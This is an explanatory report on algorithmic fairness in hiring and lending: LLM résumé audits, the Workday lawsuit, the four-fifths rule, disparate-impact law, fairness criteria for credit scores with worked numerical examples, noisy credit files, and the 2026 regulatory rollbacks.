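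In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling a model not to discriminate seemed to work in simple tests. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The researchers cut the differences to below 2.5 percent by removing the directions that represented race and gender in a model's internal calculations.

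The two audits disagree about whether Black men lose or gain, so an audit's result depends heavily on the model and the instructions. An employer that changes either one needs a new test. The audits compare résumés that differ only in signs of race or gender, so they test whether a model treats similar applicants alike. They cannot show whether it picks suitable people, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

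### Mobley v. Workday

A federal lawsuit in California is testing whether a software company can be held responsible when its many customers reject job applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, 2026, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss claims under California law. Sellers calls the decision a warning to employers (2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

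A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, an average applicant who made 100 independent applications would have a 55 percent chance of never being hired, but only a 0.4 percent chance of never getting an interview. Never getting an interview is therefore much harder to explain by chance. Even then, the cause may be a shared algorithm, widespread prejudice or a weak résumé.

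The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim about age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November 2026, in which Workday asked the judge to break up this collective and to reject proposed nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. The court has not yet ruled on Workday's arguments, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

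Workday argues, in effect, that there is no single shared system. It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. It also says that each customer chooses whether to use the features and how to configure them, and that employers make the decisions. If this is right, rejections by different customers may be less closely linked than the lawsuit suggests. But if those customers relied on the same scores, their mistakes would not be independent, even with different settings.

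Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people join such a lawsuit after employers reject them, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software made rejection more likely. Comparing the rejection rates of all applicants would be much more informative, but Workday says that the data it handed over does not include age. Without applicants' ages, nobody can calculate whether the software selected older applicants less often.

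### The four-fifths rule

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, American regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose an employer interviews 48 of 80 men (60 percent) and 18 of 40 women (45 percent). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75, so the employer fails the test. If it had interviewed two more women, the ratio would have been 0.83 and it would have passed. Even if men and women had equal prospects, a gap at least as large as the original one would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time.

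Chance matters even more in smaller pools. If an employer draws lots for 10 interviews among 20 men and 20 women, only an even split passes the four-fifths rule, because six and four gives a ratio of 0.67. A fair lottery would fail 72 percent of the time. If a quarter of applicants still got interviews, each group would need about 470 applicants for the lottery to pass 95 percent of the time.

Large pools have the opposite problem. If an employer selects 50 percent of 10,000 men and 42 percent of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84 and the employer passes, although chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The employer would have to select 800 more women to match the men's rate. The ratio can also hide large differences in rejection. Selection rates of 98 and 80 percent pass, even though the employer rejects the second group ten times as often. The Guidelines allow regulators to consider statistical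 significance and small numbers, so the rule is better understood as a reason to investigate than as a definition of discrimination.

None of the five ways of choosing in Li and colleagues' comparison would pass. Dividing a group's share of interviews by its share of applicants gives its selection rate relative to the average. For the recruiters, this is 0.71 for Black and Hispanic applicants together and 1.19 for white applicants, a ratio of 0.60. The supervised algorithm's ratio is 0.22. The exploring algorithm's is 0.40, with Asian applicants having the lowest rate. With race and sex hidden, white applicants have the lowest rate and the ratio is 0.73. Even the quotas produce a ratio of only 0.60, because choosing a handful of people from each batch makes it impossible to match exact percentages.

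### Disparate impact in American law

The rule is part of a doctrine called disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disadvantages one group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company had required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test, which disproportionately excluded Black workers and was not significantly related to job performance.

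Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991. A case that gets far enough now has three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
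3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The law therefore does not require equal selection rates. It requires an employer with unequal rates to justify them.

The federal government has largely turned against this doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued on 9 June, declares the Guidelines unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its interpretation of them, and its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date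 in January 2027. In July the EEOC voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex, according to Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026).

The law firm Ogletree notes that the doctrine remains in the statute despite these steps, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it. It adds that some states and cities are introducing requirements such as bias audits for automated hiring tools. Withdrawing the Guidelines could make it harder for employers to prove that a test is job-related, because they would lose the accepted method of doing so. The Justice Department opinion concerns Title VII, which does not cover age, so it does not directly address the age claim against Workday.

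The opinion mainly argues that the doctrine pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its decisions to even out the results across groups. The opinion cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The opinion concludes that liability should apply only where a practice suggests intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.

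Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that it rightly focuses on whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain, often because the data behind the systems does not represent all workers.

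The worry about incentives is reasonable, and the four-fifths rule makes it worse, since an employer can pass by adding one or two people from the group it selects less often. But *Ricci* also shows a limit on that incentive, because New Haven lost when the Supreme Court held that it lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping the test results. The opinion's remedy also works poorly for algorithms, since a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and almost any model that predicts past hiring decisions could be called helpful to the business.

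At the third step, a Black applicant rejected by Li and colleagues' supervised algorithm could point to their exploring algorithm as an alternative with less impact. The employer could answer that the exploring algorithm is not equally effective (27 percent against 32 percent) and that it uses race as an input. Hiding race and sex from the algorithm would remove the second objection, and Black and Hispanic applicants would still get 14 percent of interviews instead of 4. But the Justice Department considers even a neutral method intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance. A firm that chose the same algorithm to find better workers would not face that objection.

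## Lending: outcomes seen only for approved borrowers

A lender, like an employer, learns how an applicant would have done only by accepting them. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records of 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications from LendingClub, an American online lending platform. In just over half of all applications, the credit score was below 660 or missing. None of these led to a loan, so the records contain no evidence about whether such applicants would have repaid.

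A default also harms the borrower, whose damaged credit record may make it harder to get another loan. A lender can treat even approved borrowers unfairly, by charging some of them more than their risk justifies. Loans need not be scarce, however, since a bank can usually make every loan it expects to profit from. A fairness rule can therefore change how many loans the bank makes as well as who gets them.

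### What each criterion costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for people recorded as Asian, black, Hispanic or white. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on people with an 82 percent chance of avoiding default, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at standard rates.

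| Rule | How the lender sets the cut-off | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each group, at the score where 82 percent avoid default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, where 82 percent avoid default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Separately, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per group with a lottery between them, so that non-defaulters qualify equally often in each group, and so do defaulters | 80.2% |
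| Demographic parity | Separately, so that the same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

Within each group, the equal-opportunity cut-off lies between the most profitable cut-off and the demographic-parity cut-off. Equal opportunity costs the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalised odds costs more than equal opportunity because the scores predict default most accurately for white people, and under equalised odds the lender can't use that extra accuracy.

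Ignoring race costs the lender almost nothing, but it does little to help black applicants. Those who would not default are still much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would not default. Moving the single cut-off doesn't close this gap. In credit-score data on 133,165 white and 18,274 black people, *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) finds that black non-defaulters tend to have lower scores than white non-defaulters across the whole range. Under demographic parity, black non-defaulters qualify more easily than other non-defaulters.

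The profit figures are illustrative. At a score of 620, 18 percent of people default on some account, but only about 2 percent default on any particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly. That measure also does not cover people who had no accounts.

### When more approvals help a group, and when they hurt it

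The profit comparison leaves out what happens to borrowers afterwards. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this by assuming that a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls further after a default. In their simulations, the changes are +75 and −150 points. For someone who repays with probability p,

expected change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

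A loan therefore raises the expected score only if p is above two thirds. The lender usually requires a higher p, because a default loses it the money it lent while a repayment earns it only interest. If it gains $100 from a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, it needs p to be at least 80 percent to break even.

Suppose a group has 100 applicants. Twenty have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 20 have a 70 percent chance and 60 have a 50 percent chance. The lender approves the safest applicants first.

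| Applicants approved | Expected defaults | Change in the group's average score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | +10.5 | $1,000 |
| 40 | 8 | +12.0 | $0 |
| 60 | 18 | +4.5 | −$3,000 |
| 72 | 24 | 0 | −$4,800 |
| 100 | 38 | −10.5 | −$9,000 |

With no fairness rule, a lender interested only in profit approves 20 people. Approving more than 20 and up to 44 raises the group's average score by more than approving 20 does. Approving between 44 and 72 still raises the average, but by less than approving 20 does, and approving more than 72 lowers it.

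Where a fairness rule puts the lender on this scale depends on the other group. Suppose that 80 percent of the other group's applicants each have a 95 percent chance of repaying, and the rest have a 50 percent chance. If both groups have 100 applicants, the most profitable way to achieve parity is to approve 40 percent of each. This is the best result for the first group's scores, although 40 people in the other group lose their loans. If the other group has 900 applicants, turning away so many good customers would cost the lender too much, so it approves 80 percent of each group, and the first group's average score falls by 3 points. Parity is therefore riskier for a group that is a small minority of applicants.

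Equal opportunity is not always safer than parity. In the example with 900 applicants, it would require the lender to approve about 86 percent of the first group, whose average score would fall by 5 points. In Liu, Dean and colleagues' simulations with the 2003 credit scores, equal opportunity did better than parity. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, parity lowered black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity had much the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered the average, because the lender was more cautious with everyone. Liu, Dean and colleagues also show that equal opportunity can lead to fewer loans for the disadvantaged group than maximising profit, if applicants in that group who would repay were already more likely to get loans than those in the other group.

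These results rest on several assumptions:

- The lender needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does. If so, maximising profit never lowers a group's average score.
- Rejection leaves a person's score unchanged on average.
- People with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The simulations drop this assumption.
- Only one round of lending matters, and only the group's average counts.

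The changes of 75 and 150 points are also assumptions, not estimates, and they determine where harm begins. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, even applicants with a 50 percent chance of repaying would see no change in their scores on average, and no approval rate would lower the average score. A credit score is only a rough measure of welfare, since a loan that pays for urgent medical treatment may be worth a lower score.

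If a lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, both criteria become less likely to do harm, because the extra borrowers are more likely to repay than the lender thinks. Liu, Dean and colleagues suggest targeting effects on borrowers directly when a regulator has good evidence about those effects. The lender would raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as it could without giving up more than a fixed amount of profit. In the example with 100 applicants, approving 40 people instead of 20 would reach the peak and cost the lender $1,000. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a related algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a policy with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets.

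### Why early mistakes persist

All of this assumes that the lender knows the repayment probabilities, but it has to learn them from the people it approves. Suppose 85 percent of applicants of a certain type would repay, which makes lending to them profitable. The lender makes 20 trial loans to them and stops if more than four borrowers default. It has a 17 percent chance of stopping through bad luck alone. Once it stops, it gets no new evidence that could correct the mistake. But a lender that is too optimistic keeps lending, so it sees the defaults and can revise its estimate.

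The remedy is for the bank to keep approving a few applicants it would otherwise reject. If it approves 50 of them a year at random, the chance that more than four fifths of these borrowers have repaid is 79 percent after one year and about 97 percent after four. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) includes randomness in the decision rule for this reason. In its experiments, learning such a rule directly worked better than predicting repayment and then applying a cut-off.

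Lenders can, in practice, approve some applicants regardless of their credit scores. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes an experiment in which a Nigerian digital lender did this for a random half of 46,937 new applicants. It approved the other half only if they scored above its usual threshold. The lender limited first loans to between about $2.75 and $35.75, so each default cost little.

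Random approvals still cause losses for the bank and some borrowers. If only 60 percent of the trial borrowers repay, the bank in the example loses $5,000 a year on its 50 random loans, though it may recover some of this by charging its other customers more. The 20 borrowers who default each lose 150 points under the assumptions above, while the knowledge gained mostly benefits the bank and later applicants. Random approvals are therefore easier to justify for applicants close to the cut-off, or for small loans, than for applicants who will probably default on a large loan. The bank could also agree not to report defaults on trial loans, but borrowers who repaid would then need some other way to have their repayment recognized.

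Valdrighi and colleagues instead use an algorithm that estimates how rejected applicants would have done and accounts for how uncertain those estimates are. In partly simulated tests, it was about as fair and as profitable as an algorithm that was given every outcome. A lender would probably struggle to check such estimates for people like LendingClub's applicants below 660, since it has never lent to anyone like them.

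### Noisy credit files

Past rejections also affect what other lenders can learn, because people who have had few loans have little in their credit files. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the consequences for American mortgages. They linked the credit reports of 50 million people to property records and to marketing data, from which they inferred income and ethnicity. To estimate how rejected applicants would have handled a mortgage, they checked whether those applicants later fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards.

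A widely used credit score was less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. The chance that it ranked a random non-defaulter above a random defaulter was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the accuracy gaps came from the models or the data. They built their own models from up to 219 facts in each credit report. Training a separate model for each group had virtually no effect on the gaps, and neither did giving minority applicants more weight. Differences in the contents of credit files explained 46 to 53 percent of the gaps. Scores were less accurate for people with few accounts, past defaults or only one type of loan, and minority applicants were more likely to have such files. The measure of accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared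 with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14.

The rest of the gap came mostly from people who had never defaulted, possibly because minority and low-income households have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict. If so, more complete credit files would not remove the whole gap.

To find out how the noise affects approvals, Blattner and Nelson needed to know the default risk of borrowers who barely qualify. American regulators periodically examine whether banks serve their local communities, and banks lend more just before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used defaults on those extra loans to estimate the risk. Among borrowers who barely qualified, 6.9 percent of minority and 6.3 percent of non-minority borrowers defaulted, so there was little sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

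The resulting model estimates that the random error in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Banks approved about 35 percent of minority applicants, compared with more than 50 percent of others. Making the scores equally precise would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from good risks whom banks now reject. For low-income applicants, approvals would rise by only 0.8 points. The estimates assume that risks and errors follow bell curves, that competition leaves lenders with no profits and that interest rates play no part, so the 8-point figure is a rough guide to the size of the problem.

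Changing the cut-off cannot supply the missing information. Suppose 100 applicants have thin credit files, and the bank estimates that each has a 75 percent chance of repaying. In fact, half have a 95 percent chance and half have a 55 percent chance. With its usual cut-off of 80 percent, the bank rejects them all. If it lowers the cut-off to 75 percent, it approves them all and expects 25 defaults and a loss of $2,500. With better files, it could approve only the safer 50 and expect two or three defaults and a profit of $3,750. The lower cut-off would at least give all 100 people a credit record, which rejecting them would not. Blattner and Nelson describe how the lack of a record can perpetuate itself, because unequal access to credit now produces unequal credit files later.

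### Alternative data and prices

Many lenders now look beyond the standard credit report, for example at rent payments or bank transactions, but more data does not always help. When Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans (small, expensive short-term loans), the accuracy gap between groups did not shrink.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) draws on unusual access to a large American online lender that uses both traditional and non-traditional information. Software approves and prices its loans without human involvement and does not use race or gender. The audit tested prices by comparing the lender's profits from different groups. Suppose a lender wants an 8 percent return on one-year loans and recovers nothing after a default. It should charge 13.7 percent to people with a 5 percent risk of default and 20 percent to people with a 10 percent risk.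 If it mistakes the safer people for the riskier ones, it charges them 20 percent and earns a 14 percent return. Unusually high profits from one group therefore suggest that the lender overestimates that group's risk.

On 79,251 loans from 2019, the annual return was 7.7 percent for Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 9.1 percent for women and 8.3 percent for men. Coots and colleagues attribute these gaps to risk estimates that were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Caution does not explain the gaps, because the lender was aiming for relatively high returns from Black and male borrowers, whom it considered riskier.

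Black borrowers thus got relatively cheap loans, but they also defaulted more often than other borrowers. By the reasoning of the delayed-impact model, underestimating someone's risk can harm them as well as help them, since it can lead them into a loan they cannot repay.

The platform estimated borrowers' race and gender from names and addresses, and the researchers had to build their own risk model because the lender withheld its score. The audit measured profits only on loans the lender made, so it cannot show whether the lender rejected the right people. It also did not test whether the non-traditional data helped more people to borrow. It does show that a model can misprice loans for whole groups without using race or gender. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but American law forbids it.

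### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A legal alternative is to train many models and look for one that predicts about as well as the current model with a smaller gap between groups. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how American lenders do this. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. These teams typically check whether any input stands in for race or another protected characteristic, and some keep lists of permitted, doubtful and forbidden variables. The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, are also reviewed for their effects on different groups. Methods for testing models and searching for better ones varied widely.

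According to Black and colleagues, lenders do this work mainly because regulators can send examiners to inspect them without waiting for a complaint. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints. The interviews may make the industry look better than it is, because the researchers found some of the more than 100 people they approached through their own professional networks, and many of those who agreed to talk do this work for a living.

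Selective labels also limit the search, because a lender can compare models only on applicants whose repayment outcomes it knows. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) used more than 360,000 loan applications to CommBank, an Australian bank. To evaluate models on all applicants, the researchers had to simulate both the bank's decisions and the repayments.

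### Credit discrimination law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 also covers mortgages. Courts have read both laws as banning intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which was described earlier for hiring. Coots and colleagues note that assessing creditworthiness is the only justification courts have accepted for unequal effects in lending. A lender cannot justify charging one group higher prices on the grounds that its members have fewer alternatives.

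The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation implementing the 1974 act, has now rejected disparate impact under that act. It proposed the change in November 2025, after the presidential order against the doctrine. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Bureau published a largely unchanged final rule on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The rule makes three changes:

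1. It removes the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact, and declares that the act does not allow such claims.
2. It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, so that it focuses on statements of an intention to discriminate.
3. It restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that have had difficulty getting credit.

The law firm Husch Blackwell adds that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. By the spring, the Bureau had stopped using disparate impact in its inspections and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Later that month, seven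 federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose programmes (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026).

The Bureau's main argument, as summarised by the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, is that the act lacks the language about effects found in other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. The Bureau also argues that the earlier regulation relied only on the legislative history of the 1976 amendments. It expects the new rule to reduce the burden on lenders, and estimates that the rule affects about 12,000 banks and other deposit-taking institutions and 482,000 other lenders, according to the trade publication HousingWire.

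Opponents answer that the old reading is well established. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy organisation, points to 50 years of consistent support from Congress, courts and regulators, including the Bureau under three earlier administrations. Black and colleagues also observe that courts have consistently found that the act prohibits disparate impact, and they add that the Bureau's rule does not settle the question. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League (a civil rights group) and an association of community development organisations sued in Massachusetts to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

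The Bureau's textual argument is serious, and a court could accept it however useful the doctrine is. But looking only for intentional discrimination suits human loan officers better than software. The lender that overestimated women's risk did not use gender, so a search for intent would probably have found nothing. Black and colleagues found that checks by regulators were the main reason for lenders to look for such errors, and lenders would lose that reason if the checks stopped. The limits on special purpose programmes could also reduce the repayment records available for people with thin files, because these programmes can lend to people whose records other lenders lack. The Bureau expects little effect on the market, since few such programmes exist.

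Lenders cannot safely abandon their checks yet. Disparate-impact claims over mortgages remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict state rules. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* also warns that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the 1974 Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
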